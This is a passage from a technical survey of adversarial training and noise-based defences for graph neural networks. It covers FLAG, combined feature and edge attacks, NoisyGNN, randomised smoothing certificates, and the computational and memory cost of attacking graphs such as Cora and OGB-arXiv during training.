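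Â ≈ U Λ Uᵀ

Λ holds the r largest eigenvalues of Â, and U holds the matching eigenvectors, which give each node r numbers. These eigenvectors capture broad patterns, such as large groups of papers that cite one another, but leave out much fine detail. With r = 30, U and Λ represent the graph of 2,485 papers in Cora's largest connected component with about 75,000 numbers.

Unlike edges, all of these numbers can vary smoothly. Each update takes one gradient step of length ε₁ on U and a separate one of length ε₂ on Λ. It then minimises

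L = L_train + α ℓ(U + δ_U, Λ) + β ℓ(U, Λ + δ_Λ)

where ℓ is the error on labelled nodes and δ_U and δ_Λ are the two steps. The link to real edges comes from a standard approximation: a small change Δ in the matrix shifts the eigenvalue λ_i by about u_iᵀΔu_i, where u_i is its eigenvector. If we ignore the degree weights, adding an edge between nodes p and q shifts λ_i by 2u_i(p)u_i(q). The reverse does not hold, because a perturbed U and Λ usually multiply out to a dense table of fractions that no set of edges could produce. A given ε₁ therefore has no equivalent in numbers of changed edges.

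*Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* introduces PerturbEmbedding, which perturbs every hidden layer. The paper presents perturbations of features, weights and edges as cases of one framework.

All four named methods roughly preserve clean accuracy, and most improve it. The table shows a GCN's accuracy on unaltered graphs after ordinary training and after training with each method.

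| Method | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphAT | 81.4% → 82.5% | 69.3% → 73.4% | – |
| BVAT, sample-based | 81.5% → 83.4% | 70.3% → 73.1% | 79.0% → 79.6% |
| BVAT, optimisation-based | 81.5% → 83.6% | 70.3% → 74.0% | 79.0% → 79.9% |
| LAT | 81.4% → 82.3% | 70.9% → 72.1% | 79.0% → 78.8% |
| SAT | 86.6% → 85.2% | 71.2% → 72.4% | 85.6% → 85.8% |

The SAT figures are higher partly because Li and colleagues train on 10% of the nodes, which is more labels than the usual 20 per class. The gains on Citeseer look solid, but some of the others are small. Feng and colleagues test on 1,000 papers, so their gain of 1.1 points on Cora amounts to 11 more papers classified correctly. They give no error margins. They also combined GraphAT with VAT. The combination improved accuracy most consistently on nodes with only one or two neighbours, where the graph offers little information.

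### FLAG and "free" training

In *Robust Optimization as Data Augmentation for Large-scale Graphs*, Kong, Li and colleagues (2022) perturb features to raise clean accuracy. They treat their method, FLAG, as data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of the training data so that the model does not fit the originals too closely. Their experiments measure performance on clean data and include no attacks on edges.

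FLAG saves time by using each backward pass for both the perturbation and the weights. In adversarial training with PGD, M passes build the perturbation and one more updates the weights. The first M passes can also supply gradients for the weights, but PGD doesn't use them. "Free" adversarial training, an earlier method for images, updates the weights and the perturbation together on every pass. It goes through each batch M times in a row and cuts the number of epochs by the same factor, so the total time stays about the same as for ordinary training.

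Kong and colleagues saw a weakness in this. Each perturbation targets the weights as they were before the latest update, so it is slightly out of date when the model trains on it. FLAG therefore holds the weights still until the perturbation is finished:

1. Add random noise between −α and α to every feature.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass, which gives gradients for both the features and the weights.
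3. Add 1/M of the weight gradient to a running total, and move each feature by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. After M passes, update the weights once using the total.

The update is

θ_new = θ − (τ/M) Σ_{t=1…M} ∇_θ L( f_θ(x + δ_t), y )

where τ is the learning rate and δ_t is the perturbation in pass t. Kong and colleagues use M = 3. They leave out the projection step, so only the number and size of the steps limit the perturbation. On some datasets they also use larger steps for unlabelled nodes, which they found helpful.

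The five-paper graph shows the double use. The table starts from zero noise for simplicity and uses α = 0.1. Its last column shows how strongly each pass pushes up the only trainable weight, which multiplies the neighbours' values.

| Pass | Shift in each paper's value | Total loss | Push on the neighbour weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.508 | 0.553 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.613 | 0.604 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.739 | 0.652 |

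The average push is 0.603, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the weight rises from 1 to 1.060. Three-step PGD would have needed a fourth pass and trained only on the largest perturbation. FLAG trains on small, medium and large perturbations, and Kong and colleagues credit this variety for its better results.

The FLAG paper tests the method on the Open Graph Benchmark, a collection of large datasets that includes OGB-arXiv. The next table compares ordinary training with FLAG for four network designs. The products dataset links goods that customers buy together. The score for proteins is ROC-AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

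| Network | Products (accuracy) | OGB-arXiv (accuracy) | Proteins (ROC-AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | – | 71.74% → 72.04% | 72.51% → 71.71% |
| GraphSAGE | 78.70% → 79.36% | 71.49% → 72.19% | 77.68% → 76.57% |
| GAT | 79.45% → 81.76% | 73.65% → 73.71% | – |
| DeeperGCN | 80.98% → 81.93% | 71.92% → 72.14% | 85.80% → 85.96% |

FLAG usually improves scores, but mostly by less than one point. The two drops were on the proteins dataset, whose nodes have no features. The GCN and GraphSAGE runs used averages of edge features instead, while DeeperGCN used sums. The largest gain was in predicting interactions between drugs, where a GCN's score rose from 37.07% to 51.41%. This score is the share of true links that the model ranked above all but the top 20 false ones.

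FLAG makes three passes per update, so it is considerably slower than ordinary training over the same number of epochs. Kong and colleagues also tried a version with fewer epochs. On the products dataset, this version took 91 minutes to train, compared with 88 minutes for 100 epochs of ordinary GAT training. It reached 80.64% accuracy, with about half the full method's gain over ordinary training. PGD and "free" training both used eight steps, compared with FLAG's three. PGD reached 80.96%, and "free" training reached 79.42%, no better than the ordinary model.

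Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy on photographs. Kong and colleagues suspect that it raises accuracy here because of the type of feature more than the type of network. Features such as word indicators take only a few separate values, which leaves room around each data point for harmless perturbations. In support, they found that FLAG also raised the accuracy of a plain neural network that ignores edges, from 61.06% to 62.41% on the products dataset. They also added random noise to Cora's features to make them continuous. Training with a one-step attack improved accuracy on the original features but reduced it once the noise was large enough. They acknowledge that they have no rigorous theory to support their explanation.

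### Does training on features protect against changed edges?

Smoother predictions might also resist edge attacks, since a new edge affects a node only by changing the values that reach it. Feng and colleagues tested GraphAT only against feature perturbations, which cut accuracy on Citeseer by 21.1% of its clean value for an ordinary GCN and 4.1% for GraphAT. Jin and Zhang tested LAT against edge changes made by Nettack and reported that the attack succeeded less often than it did against an ordinary GCN.

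Li and colleagues ran the most direct comparison. They attacked 1,000 test nodes, allowing each node as many edge changes as it had edges. The table gives accuracy on the attacked nodes. GraphVAT combines GraphAT and VAT.

| Training | Cora, Nettack | Cora, PGD | Pubmed, Nettack | Pubmed, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GCN | 5.3% | 7.0% | 3.4% | 4.6% |
| PGD on edges | 10.1% | 45.2% | 8.6% | 62.3% |
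| BVAT | 12.3% | 23.6% | 9.6% | 15.7% |
| GraphVAT | 10.4% | 20.7% | 9.3% | 16.3% |
| LAT | 6.7% | 18.8% | 4.4% | 14.7% |
| SAT without perturbations | 66.5% | 56.1% | 77.0% | 69.6% |
| SAT | 69.5% | 69.6% | 82.0% | 75.8% |

Adversarial training on features gives a little protection. BVAT does slightly better than edge training against Nettack on Cora, but it classifies only 12.3% of the targets correctly. LAT barely improves on the ordinary model under Nettack, which is hard to reconcile with Jin and Zhang's result. The attack budget lets an attacker replace half of a node's neighbours or delete them all, so these methods might do better against smaller attacks.

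SAT's large gains come mostly from compressing the graph rather than from adversarial training. On Cora under Nettack, compression alone raises accuracy from 5.3% to 66.5%, and the adversarial perturbations add only three points. The perturbations help more under PGD, adding 13.5 points, and they also recover most of the clean accuracy that compression loses.

Li and colleagues computed the attacks on an ordinary GCN and then applied them to the other models. This makes SAT's success less certain than the failures of BVAT and LAT. If edges chosen to fool another model already defeat BVAT and LAT, an attack tailored to them would do at least as well. But SAT may succeed because it discards the fine detail in which those edges show up, and an attacker who knew about this compression could choose different edges.

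The protection is weak partly because the perturbations used in training are small. In the standard preparation of Cora, each paper's features are scaled to add up to 1, so a paper with 16 words has a feature vector of length 0.25. A false citation brings in another paper's whole feature vector, which at that length is about eight times as long as the perturbation of 0.03 that Deng and colleagues use in sample-based BVAT.

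The two kinds of training can also change a model's weights in opposite directions. In the five-paper example, an ordinary update raised the neighbour weight from 1 to 1.055. The FLAG update raised it to 1.060, while training on the false edge lowered it to 0.955. When a paper's own features are unreliable, its neighbours provide useful extra information, so the model learns to depend on them more. That dependence is harmful if an attacker is choosing the neighbours. A real network has thousands of weights and may not behave this way, but the example shows why resistance to one attack doesn't guarantee resistance to the other.

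### Attacking features and edges together

The obvious remedy is to train against both. Zhang, Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Robust Graph Fine-Tuning with Adversarial Graph Prompting*, do this for models pre-trained on a large collection of unlabelled graphs. They start with a five-layer network pre-trained on two million molecules, with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges. They freeze this network and train only a classifier and a set of prompts, which are small vectors added to each node's values before every layer. The trainable part is 2.6% of the size of the full model.

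Adversarial graph prompting (AGP) solves

min_P max_{E_x, E_a} L( X + E_x, A + E_a ; P )

where P stands for the prompts, E_x for the change to the features and E_a for the change to the edges. After 30 epochs on clean data, each update runs an attack called JointPGD. At every step the attack moves the features by the sign of their gradient and cuts them back to the permitted range. It also takes a gradient step on the edge flips and keeps only the largest values, up to the budget. At the end it draws whole edges at random, as in PGD. The prompts then learn from three losses: the error on the attacked graph, the error on the clean graph, and the disagreement between the two predictions.

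Zhang and colleagues prove that suitable prompts can cancel any corruption of features and edges. But their proof treats the layers as linear, inverts the adjacency matrix and builds the prompts from the exact corruption, which a defender would not know.

The experiments are better evidence. On seven datasets of molecular properties, Zhang and colleagues compared AGP with full fine-tuning, which retrains every weight. Under edge attacks, average ROC-AUC was 72.4% for AGP and 64.4% for full fine-tuning. When the attacker changed both edges and features, the averages were 68.9% and 57.4%. On clean molecules, AGP trained on the combined attack scored 73.3% and full fine-tuning 71.9%. However, neither full fine-tuning nor the four other methods trained on attacked graphs. The combined test also ran only ten steps of JointPGD, the same attack that AGP had trained on.

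Performance on clean data depends on how the losses are combined. On BACE, one of the seven datasets, training on the clean loss alone gave a ROC-AUC of 81.5% on clean molecules and 54.5% under attack. Training on the adversarial loss alone gave 78.7% on clean molecules and 77.4% under attack. Training on all three losses gave 82.9% on clean molecules and 78.1% under attack.

*Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) observes that most work on defences deals with changed edges rather than changed features, and proposes GCORN, a GCN variant designed for changed features. GCORN keeps the network's weight matrices close to orthonormal, which limits how much a layer can amplify a perturbation. This makes the network more robust without the need to generate attacks during training.

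## What does training with random noise do, and how does it differ?

Training with random noise alters some edges, features or hidden values at random in each step, instead of searching for damaging changes, and then updates the weights to lower the model's error under those alterations. This adds little computation because drawing random numbers takes no gradient steps. But most random changes do little harm, so the model is rarely trained on the changes an attacker would choose.

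### An average instead of a maximum

Noise training minimises the average loss over randomly altered graphs:

min_θ E_{G̃ ~ φ(G)} Σ_i ℓ( f_θ(G̃)_i , y_i )

Here φ is the noise scheme, which turns the clean graph G into a random graph G̃, and E is the average over the possible G̃. Adversarial training replaces this average with a maximum over B(G). If every noisy graph is within the attacker's budget, the average cannot exceed the maximum, but can be far below it.

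Suppose the noise flips exactly one of the ten pairs in the five-paper graph from the earlier sections, with each pair equally likely. For each kind of training, the table shows the loss being minimized and the neighbour weight after one update from a starting value of 1.

| Training | Total loss | Neighbour weight after one update |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the clean graph | 0.508 | 1.055 |
| Noise, averaged over all ten changes | 0.863 | 1.027 |
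| Adversarial, on the worst change (adding C–E) | 1.508 | 0.955 |

A model trained with random noise gives neighbours less weight than one trained the ordinary way, but that weight still rises. Adding C–E is the only change that pushes a paper past the boundary between classes, and its effect is diluted by nine milder changes. One of those nine, adding A–C, even lowers the loss.

With five papers, a random draw includes C–E one time in ten. In the largest component of Cora, a budget of 5% allows 253 changes among 3,086,370 pairs, so a random draw includes any particular edge about once in 12,200 times. Over 1,000 training steps with fresh noise, the chance that at least one draw includes that edge is about 8%. Even if 100 edges would each change the prediction for a paper, only about one draw in 122 would include any of them. If changing the prediction requires two particular edges together,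 the chance is about one in 150 million per draw.

Random changes also did much less harm than chosen ones on Citeseer. Gosch and colleagues compared PGD with DICE, an attack that deletes random edges within classes and adds random edges between classes. DICE is more harmful than pure noise because it uses the labels, but changing 25% of the edges this way lowered an ordinary GCN's accuracy only from 73.4% to 68.8%. PGD with the same budget lowered it to 46.4%. An adversarially trained GPRGNN lost 0.6 points under DICE and 8.9 under PGD, so training against chosen changes also protected it well against random ones.

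### Dropping edges at random

Dai, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, proposed random edge dropping as a low-computation form of adversarial training. Each training step deletes some edges at random, updates the weights using the remaining graph and then restores the edges. On Cora's largest component, this takes about 5,000 random draws per step, one for each edge, and doesn't require computing gradients for the three million node pairs.

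Edge dropping trains the model on a different subset of each paper's citations every time, so the model cannot depend on any one of them. However, edge dropping never adds a false edge. In the five-paper graph, the worst single deletion raises the loss to 0.887, while adding C–E raises it to 1.508.

### Noise inside the network

RobustGCN, which Zhu, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Robust Graph Convolutional Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2019), builds noise into its description of each node by storing a mean and a variance for every hidden value instead of a single number. Each layer combines the neighbours' means and variances separately, and gives less weight to neighbours with high variance. It multiplies the weight by e^(−variance), which is 0.90 for a variance of 0.1 and 0.14 for a variance of 2. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues hoped that tampered nodes would have high variances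 and so pass on less of the damage. After the last layer, the network draws random values from these distributions, so the classifier must handle noise whose size the network has learned.

*A Simple and Yet Fairly Effective Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Ennadir, Abbahaddou and colleagues, 2024) presents a simpler method, NoisyGNN, which adds Gaussian noise to the hidden values of some layers during both training and prediction. It doesn't add noise to every layer because earlier work had found that doing so could ruin a model's accuracy on new data. The noise level β is tuned on the validation nodes.

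The theoretical argument is that noise blurs the effect of an attack. Suppose an attack changes the adjacency matrix from A to A′ and so shifts the network's output. With noise of variance β, the output is a bell curve instead of a point, and the attack shifts the whole curve. The KL divergence between the two curves is

‖ f(A,X) − f(A′,X) ‖² / (2β)

If the shift has length 1, the divergence is 0.5 for β = 1 and 0.125 for β = 4. More noise makes the two curves overlap more, so the attack has less effect on what the model is likely to predict. But noise also makes the real differences between classes harder to detect, and Ennadir and colleagues warn that too much noise harms accuracy.

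For a two-layer GCN, they prove that the divergence is at most

γ = 2 ( ‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖ ‖X‖ ε )² / β

where W₁ and W₂ are the weights of the two layers, X holds the features and ε is the size of the change in the adjacency matrix. This guarantee is weak in practice. The paper measures size by the spectral norm, the most that a matrix can stretch a vector, and adding a single edge already makes ε equal to 1. At that size, the bound is no tighter than the limit that the weights and features place on the distance between any two outputs. The network can also offset the noise by learning larger weights, which raise γ again.

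Ennadir and colleagues also claim that robustness on average over all permitted graphs implies robustness in the worst case. They assume in their proof that the average over the worst graphs is no larger than the average over all graphs. This is wrong in the five-paper example, where the worst change gives a loss of 1.508 and the average loss is 0.863. The bound on γ does not depend on this claim, because its proof limits the shift for each permitted graph separately.

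The experiments compared a noisy GCN with RobustGCN and several other defences. The table gives accuracy on clean graphs and after attacks that changed 10% of the edges. Mettack is a poisoning attack that estimates how each change will affect the trained model.

| | Cora, RobustGCN | Cora, NoisyGNN | Citeseer, RobustGCN | Citeseer, NoisyGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 83.5% | 83.2% | 72.3% | 71.9% |
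| DICE | 80.0% | 80.5% | 67.8% | 70.4% |
| PGD | 72.4% | 73.4% | 56.2% | 62.2% |
| Mettack | 70.7% | 74.5% | 68.7% | 70.4% |

On Cora, NoisyGNN lost 2.7 points of accuracy under the DICE attack and 9.8 under PGD, so it too was better protected against random changes than against deliberately chosen ones. Ennadir and colleagues do not report tailoring the edge attacks to the noisy model, and an attack adapted to it might do more damage.

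They report that clean accuracy was comparable to an ordinary GCN's and sometimes higher, but give no figures for the ordinary GCN alongside these. The clearest evidence that the noise itself helps comes from adding it to two existing defences that filter out suspicious edges. With 25% of Cora's edges changed, the noise raised the defended GCNs' accuracy by 0.6 to 2.9 points, depending on the attack.

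The results also conflict with one prediction of the theory. The bound is larger for GIN, a GNN that adds up neighbours' values without degree weights, which led Ennadir and colleagues to suggest that GCNs are more robust. Yet with 10% of the edges changed by PGD, the noisy GIN was more accurate than the noisy GCN on all four datasets (79.9% versus 73.4% on Cora). This may be because the attacks were designed on a GCN and transferred poorly to GIN.

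NoisyGNN adds very little computation. Training took 1.29 seconds on Cora and 2.41 seconds on Pubmed, while RobustGCN took 1.16 and 34.19 seconds. Ennadir and colleagues describe the added computation as independent of the graph's size, but if every node gets its own noise, it must grow with the number of nodes. With 16 hidden values per node, each pass needs about 43,000 random numbers on Cora and 315,000 on Pubmed, which is still trivial compared with the computation a gradient search needs.

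### Randomised smoothing: a vote with a guarantee

None of these methods can promise that a prediction will survive an attack. Randomised smoothing can, within limits. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, adapted it to graphs. It works as follows:

1. Train a model on noisy graphs, so that it learns to classify them correctly.
2. At prediction time, make many noisy copies of the graph. In each copy, delete every existing edge with probability p₋ and add every absent edge with probability p₊.
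3. Run the model on every copy and give each node the class that wins the most votes.
4. Use the winner's share of the votes to calculate how many edge changes could not alter the result.

The noise needs separate probabilities because most pairs of papers have no edge. If it flipped each pair in Cora-ML with a probability of 1%, each paper would gain about 28 random neighbours, compared with about six real ones.

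The guarantee depends on how much the noisy copies of two similar graphs overlap. Suppose p₋ is 0.6, p₊ is 0.01, and the model classifies a paper as biology in 90% of the noisy copies. An attacker adds one edge. This edge is missing from 99% of the original graph's noisy copies. The noise also deletes it from 60% of the attacked graph's copies, and these look like the original's copies that lack the edge.

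In the worst case, the model never votes for biology when the false edge is present. All the original biology votes then came from the 99% of copies without that edge, so biology received 0.90/0.99 = 91% of the votes from those copies. In the attacked graph, 60% of copies lack the edge, so biology still gets at least 0.6 × 0.91 = 55% of all votes, a majority. The added edge therefore cannot change the result, whichever edge the attacker chose and whatever the network computes.

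By the same calculation, the original share must be above 82.5% to guarantee the result against one added edge, while 69.7% is enough for one deleted edge. The certified radius is the number of changes covered, with additions and deletions counted separately. The changes can be anywhere in the graph. Allowing several changes creates more cases to consider, but Bojchevski and colleagues group the possible noisy graphs so that the number of cases depends only on the radius, not on the size of the graph.

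The guarantee is probabilistic because nobody can run the model on every possible noisy copy. A sample of copies only estimates the share of votes, so the calculation uses the lower end of a confidence interval. For example, if 99,000 of 100,000 copies agree, the lower end is about 98.9%. Bojchevski and colleagues used a million copies and accepted a 1% risk that the interval would miss the true share.

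The guarantee also covers only whether the vote stays the same, so a guaranteed vote can still be wrong. Certified accuracy is therefore the share of nodes whose vote is both correct and guaranteed to stay the same under a given number of changes to the input.

### More noise, larger radius, less information

A larger radius requires more noise, and noise destroys information that the model needs. The trade-off is easiest to see when the noise only deletes edges. If the attacker adds k edges, the noise removes all of them in a share p₋^k of the copies. Unless this share is above one half, even a unanimous vote on the original graph guarantees nothing. The table shows the largest k that meets this condition and how often a paper with three citations loses all of them to the noise.

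| Chance of deleting each edge | Most added edges the guarantee can cover | Copies in which a three-citation paper has no edges left |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 6% |
| 60% | 1 | 22% |
| 80% | 3 | 51% |
| 90% | 6 | 73% |

To cover six false edges, the model must classify most copies of such a paper from its words alone.

Bojchevski and colleagues measured how the noise level affects a GCN when the attacker changes the words in papers instead of the edges. The table gives the largest certified radius, averaged over papers.

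| Chance of deleting a word | Chance of adding a word | Deleted words covered | Added words covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| 60% | 1% | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| 80% | 1% | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| 80% | 0% | 18.66 | 2.14 |

With equal probabilities, accuracy stayed reasonable only up to 10% noise. With separate probabilities, clean accuracy on Cora-ML varied by at most 2% across the noise levels tested. The main drawback of heavier noise was that fewer papers had any guarantee at small radii.

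Changes to edges were harder to guard against than changes to words, and added edges were the hardest. Most papers have few citations, so a few false ones can outweigh the real ones. Bojchevski and colleagues concluded that none of the three GNNs they tested was really robust, especially to changed edges. They also pointed out that a guarantee against deletions is useful when an attacker has already added false edges to a graph. Deleting those edges restores the clean graph, so the guarantee also covers the prediction on the clean graph.

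### Adversarially trained models under random noise

Gosch and colleagues applied smoothing to models on Citeseer, using 100,000 noisy copies of the graph. They deleted 60% of edges and gave every absent edge a 1% chance of being added. The clean accuracy of an ordinary GCN fell from 72.0% without noise to 38.3% with it, while a GPRGNN adversarially trained with LR-BCD stayed at 72.3%. The table gives certified accuracies and the share of votes that each guarantee requires, by the calculation above.

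| Changes covered | Votes needed | Ordinary GCN | Ordinary GPRGNN | Adversarially trained GPRGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 38.3% | 56.2% | 72.3% |
| 1 deleted edge | 69.7% | 25.2% | 52.0% | 71.9% |
| 5 deleted edges | 95.9% | 4.8% | 46.1% | 69.8% |
| 1 added edge | 82.5% | 15.6% | 50.2% | 71.1% |
| 3 added edges | 99.0% | 1.7% | 44.1% | 69.1% |

Adversarial training accounts for only part of the 34-point gap in the first row. Switching from GCN to GPRGNN without adversarial training added 18 points, and adversarial training together with self-training added the other 16. The same combination did not help the GCN, which scored 35.3% after training with LR-BCD. The scores are averages over three data splits, with standard errors of around seven points for the GCN.

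The noise in this test was also extreme. The largest component of Citeseer has 2,110 papers with about 3.5 edges each, and the noise leaves an average paper with 1.4 real neighbours and 21 random ones. Bojchevski and colleagues had used these probabilities for words. When they smoothed edges and words together, they gave each absent edge only a 0.002% chance of being added. Gosch and colleagues also do not mention training any of the models on the smoothing noise, so the GCN may not have been trained to handle it.

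A model that keeps its accuracy when 94% of a paper's neighbours are random probably relies mostly on the paper's own words. A model that ignored edges completely would have the same certified accuracy at every radius, and the last column comes close to this. These figures show that the adversarially trained GPRGNN is very stable, but not that it makes good use of the graph while resisting attacks.

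Ennadir and colleagues used the same kind of certificate to compare NoisyGNN with an ordinary GCN. Noise in the hidden layers raised certified accuracy on Cora and Citeseer, so training with one kind of noise can help a model withstand another.

### The cost moves to prediction

Training a model for smoothing takes little more computation than ordinary training, since each step needs only one noisy graph. Most of the extra computation comes at prediction. An ordinary model classifies every node in a single pass, while the certificates of Bojchevski and colleagues take a million passes. All the nodes share the same noisy copies, and certifying every test node in Cora-ML with a GCN took just under 25 minutes, or 0.54 seconds per node. The passes are independent, so several processors can divide them up. But if the graph gains a new paper or citation, the vote has to be run again. Adversarial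 training needs its heavy computation only once, during training, and each prediction afterwards takes a single pass.

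## Why is generating adversarial graphs in every training step expensive?

Generating adversarial graphs in every training step slows training because each weight update first requires a search that runs the network many times. The search can also run out of memory because it includes edges that could be added, and pairs of nodes without an edge vastly outnumber those with one.

### Counting the passes

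Gradient passes are a convenient measure of computation. Each consists of a forward pass, which computes the predictions and the loss, followed by a backward pass, which computes the gradients. Ordinary training on a whole graph makes one gradient pass per epoch. An attack needs one for every step, because each step starts from the edges the previous step produced. With T attack steps, an epoch takes T + 1 gradient passes.

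Gosch and colleagues attack both the training graph and the validation nodes in every epoch. Each attack takes 20 steps, and each step needs a gradient pass, so the two attacks add 40 gradient passes per epoch.

| Part of an epoch | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on the training graph | 0 | 20 |
| Weight update | 1 | 1 |
| Attack on the validation nodes | 0 | 20 |
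| Total | 1 | 41 |

Almost half of these passes do not train the model at all. They only help to choose which epoch's weights to keep.

The first ten epochs are a warm-up without attacks, so a run of the maximum 3,000 epochs takes 10 + 2,990 × 41 = 122,600 gradient passes, compared with 3,000 for ordinary training of the same length. Most runs should be shorter, because training stops after 200 epochs without improvement. If the best weights appeared at epoch 300, the run would end at epoch 500, after 20,100 passes. Self-training adds one ordinary run at the start, which hardly changes the total.

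The cost of adversarial training relative to ordinary training is then roughly

(2T + 1) × c × E_adv / E_ord

where c is the cost of an average pass compared with an ordinary one, and E_adv and E_ord are the numbers of epochs that the two kinds of training need.

The value of c is above 1 because the network has to process the candidate edges as well as the real ones. On OGB-arXiv, a block of three million candidates raises the number of edges in the computation from 1.2 million to 4.2 million. On Cora-ML, a block of 500,000 raises it 64-fold. Total computation grows much less, since much of it is multiplying features by weights, which doesn't involve edges. For the GPRGNN that Gosch and colleagues train, with its ten rounds of combining neighbours' values, the candidates add about 13% to the multiplications in a forward pass on Cora-ML and 29% on OGB-arXiv. Running time may increase by more,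 because computers handle scattered edges less efficiently than dense tables.

The number of epochs relative to standard training varies between methods. Xu and colleagues trained for 1,000 iterations with edge attacks and 200 without, which multiplies the cost by another factor of five. For GraphAT, which perturbs features, Feng and colleagues found that performance levelled off after about 100 epochs, as it did for an ordinary GCN.

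Attack steps have to run one after another, and the weights can't be updated until the last one finishes. Extra processors therefore help less than they do in randomised smoothing, which also needs many passes but can run them at the same time because they are independent.

Training with 20 attack steps is already a compromise, since the LR-BCD attack in the final test runs for 400. Using 400 steps during training would take 801 gradient passes per epoch. Attacks that end by drawing random graphs, such as PGD, also need a forward pass to evaluate each draw.

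### Can the attack and the weight update share passes?

FLAG, the feature method described earlier, saves time by using each backward pass to update both the perturbation and the weights. This is harder when the attack changes edges. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) adapts "free" training, which relies on the same sharing, but keeps separate passes for the attack and the model. One reason is that the two often use different losses. The other is that the attack computes its gradient on a graph with partly present edges, while the model trains on a graph with whole edges drawn from the attack's result, so the model needs its own gradient.

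That study deals with graph transformers, networks in which nodes can exchange information without sharing an edge. These networks get information about the graph's structure from positional encodings, which are numbers describing each node's place in the graph. Ordinary training can compute the encodings once and store them. When an attack changes an edge, the encodings change too, so adversarial training has to recompute them for every altered graph. Computing them is one of the most computationally demanding steps for many graph transformers.

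The training data here consists of many separate graphs, which ordinary training processes in batches. The attack has to process them one at a time, partly because its steps and the encodings are hard to compute in parallel. For a batch of |B| graphs, training needs at least 2|B| times as many model evaluations as usual, so a batch of 32 needs at least 64 evaluations instead of one. Each evaluation covers one graph instead of 32, so the arithmetic does not grow 64-fold, but the processor loses most of the benefit of working on the graphs together.

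### Why not compute the attack once and reuse it?

If the attack ran only once, before training, training would proceed as usual on the altered graph. The model would learn to classify correctly with those particular false edges in place, much like a model trained on a poisoned graph, but it would not learn to withstand the different edges an attacker could choose after training.

Each weight update also makes the latest attack out of date. The update lowers the loss on the attacked graph, so the changes that the attack found become less effective.

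It is less clear how quickly an attack loses strength as the model changes. Ngo and colleagues tested PR-BCD with edges chosen by attacking a GCN. On Cora, it was the strongest evasion attack against GCNs at every budget, but against three other types of network it did no better than FGA, a simpler gradient attack. This suggests that which edges are effective depends on the model. However, they found only marginal differences between this version of PR-BCD and one tailored to the model under attack. Neither test measures how quickly an attack weakens during training, when the weights change a little at a time but always in the direction that defeats the last attack.

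### How much memory the search needs

An attack that considers every pair of nodes has to store at least one number per pair. OGB-arXiv has 169,343 nodes and therefore

169,343 × 169,342 / 2 ≈ 14.3 billion pairs

At four bytes per number, that is 57 GB. The graphics card that Gosch and colleagues used for this graph had 40 GB.

The next table shows how quickly this grows, using sizes Geisler and colleagues report. They count a full matrix, which has two entries per pair, so the last column shows half their figures. Products and Papers 100M are larger graphs from the same collection as OGB-arXiv.

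| Graph | Nodes | Memory for existing edges only | Memory for one number per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 2,995 | 0.17 MB | 18 MB |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 1.8 MB | 0.78 GB |
| OGB-arXiv | 169,343 | 23 MB | 57 GB |
| Products | 2.4 million | 2.5 GB | 12 TB |
| Papers 100M | 111 million | 32 GB | 25,000 TB |

A graph with ten times as many nodes needs a hundred times as much memory for its node pairs. The memory for existing edges grows far more slowly, because a typical paper in a larger citation network does not cite ten times as many others.

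Besides the minimum of one number per pair, the attack needs memory for each pair's gradient, the altered adjacency matrix, its degree-weighted version and the gradients of both. Geisler and colleagues put the total for Pubmed at about 20 GB, 13 times the size of its full matrix. Scaling this by the square of the number of nodes gives 20 × (169,343 / 19,717)² ≈ 1,500 GB for OGB-arXiv. Gosch and colleagues estimate "multiple terabytes" for the older dense method, which is somewhat higher but of the same order. Both figures are extrapolations, since no one could run the attack on a graph that large to measure its memory use.

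PR-BCD and LR-BCD avoid the problem by storing numbers only for the candidate edges in their current block. Three million candidates take 12 MB, plus another 48 MB if the software records both endpoints of each one as eight-byte numbers.

Gosch and colleagues report that adversarial training with LR-BCD on OGB-arXiv needs less than 20 GB of memory. This is much more than the block itself takes up, probably because the backward pass uses intermediate values saved from the forward pass. If the software stores a separate message for each edge in each direction, GPRGNN has 8.3 million messages per round of combining neighbours, each with 40 numbers, one per class. These take 1.3 GB per round, or 13 GB for ten rounds. The block would then raise memory use considerably, since 72% of the messages travel along candidate edges.

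On still larger graphs, the memory needed to train the network itself becomes the limit. Geisler and colleagues found that training a three-layer GCN on Products takes about 30 GB of memory, even without an attack.

### How long training takes

With LR-BCD, an epoch of adversarial training on OGB-arXiv takes about 10 seconds, so the maximum of 3,000 epochs would take about 8.3 hours on a single graphics card. If the 10 seconds cover all 41 gradient passes, each pass takes about 0.24 seconds. Training against the 400-step test attack instead would take more than three minutes per epoch and almost a week for 3,000 epochs.

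Gosch and colleagues do not give the time for an ordinary epoch on the same card, but an earlier measurement allows a rough estimate of the slowdown. Geisler and colleagues trained a model on OGB-arXiv for 500 epochs and then attacked it with 500 steps of PR-BCD, all in less than two minutes. Even if the attack had taken no time, an ordinary epoch would have taken less than 0.24 seconds. Ten seconds is at least 40 times as long, which fits the count of 41 passes. The agreement is partly luck, because the two experiments used different networks and different hardware.

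On a small graph such as Cora, fixed overheads could keep the slowdown well below 41-fold, as they seem to do for BVAT. They might reduce the slowdown less for edge attacks, because these add hundreds of thousands of candidate edges to the graph.

### What the 2026 benchmark says about attack times

Ngo and colleagues ran attacks on a larger scale. Some of their jobs took more than 120 hours for a single split of the data, so they made that the time limit and marked longer jobs as out of resources. On OGB-arXiv, only three attacks finished, and only against two of the four undefended networks, GCN and GraphSAGE. These attacks were PR-BCD, SGA (which searches only a small subgraph around its target), and the simple baseline based on degrees and features.

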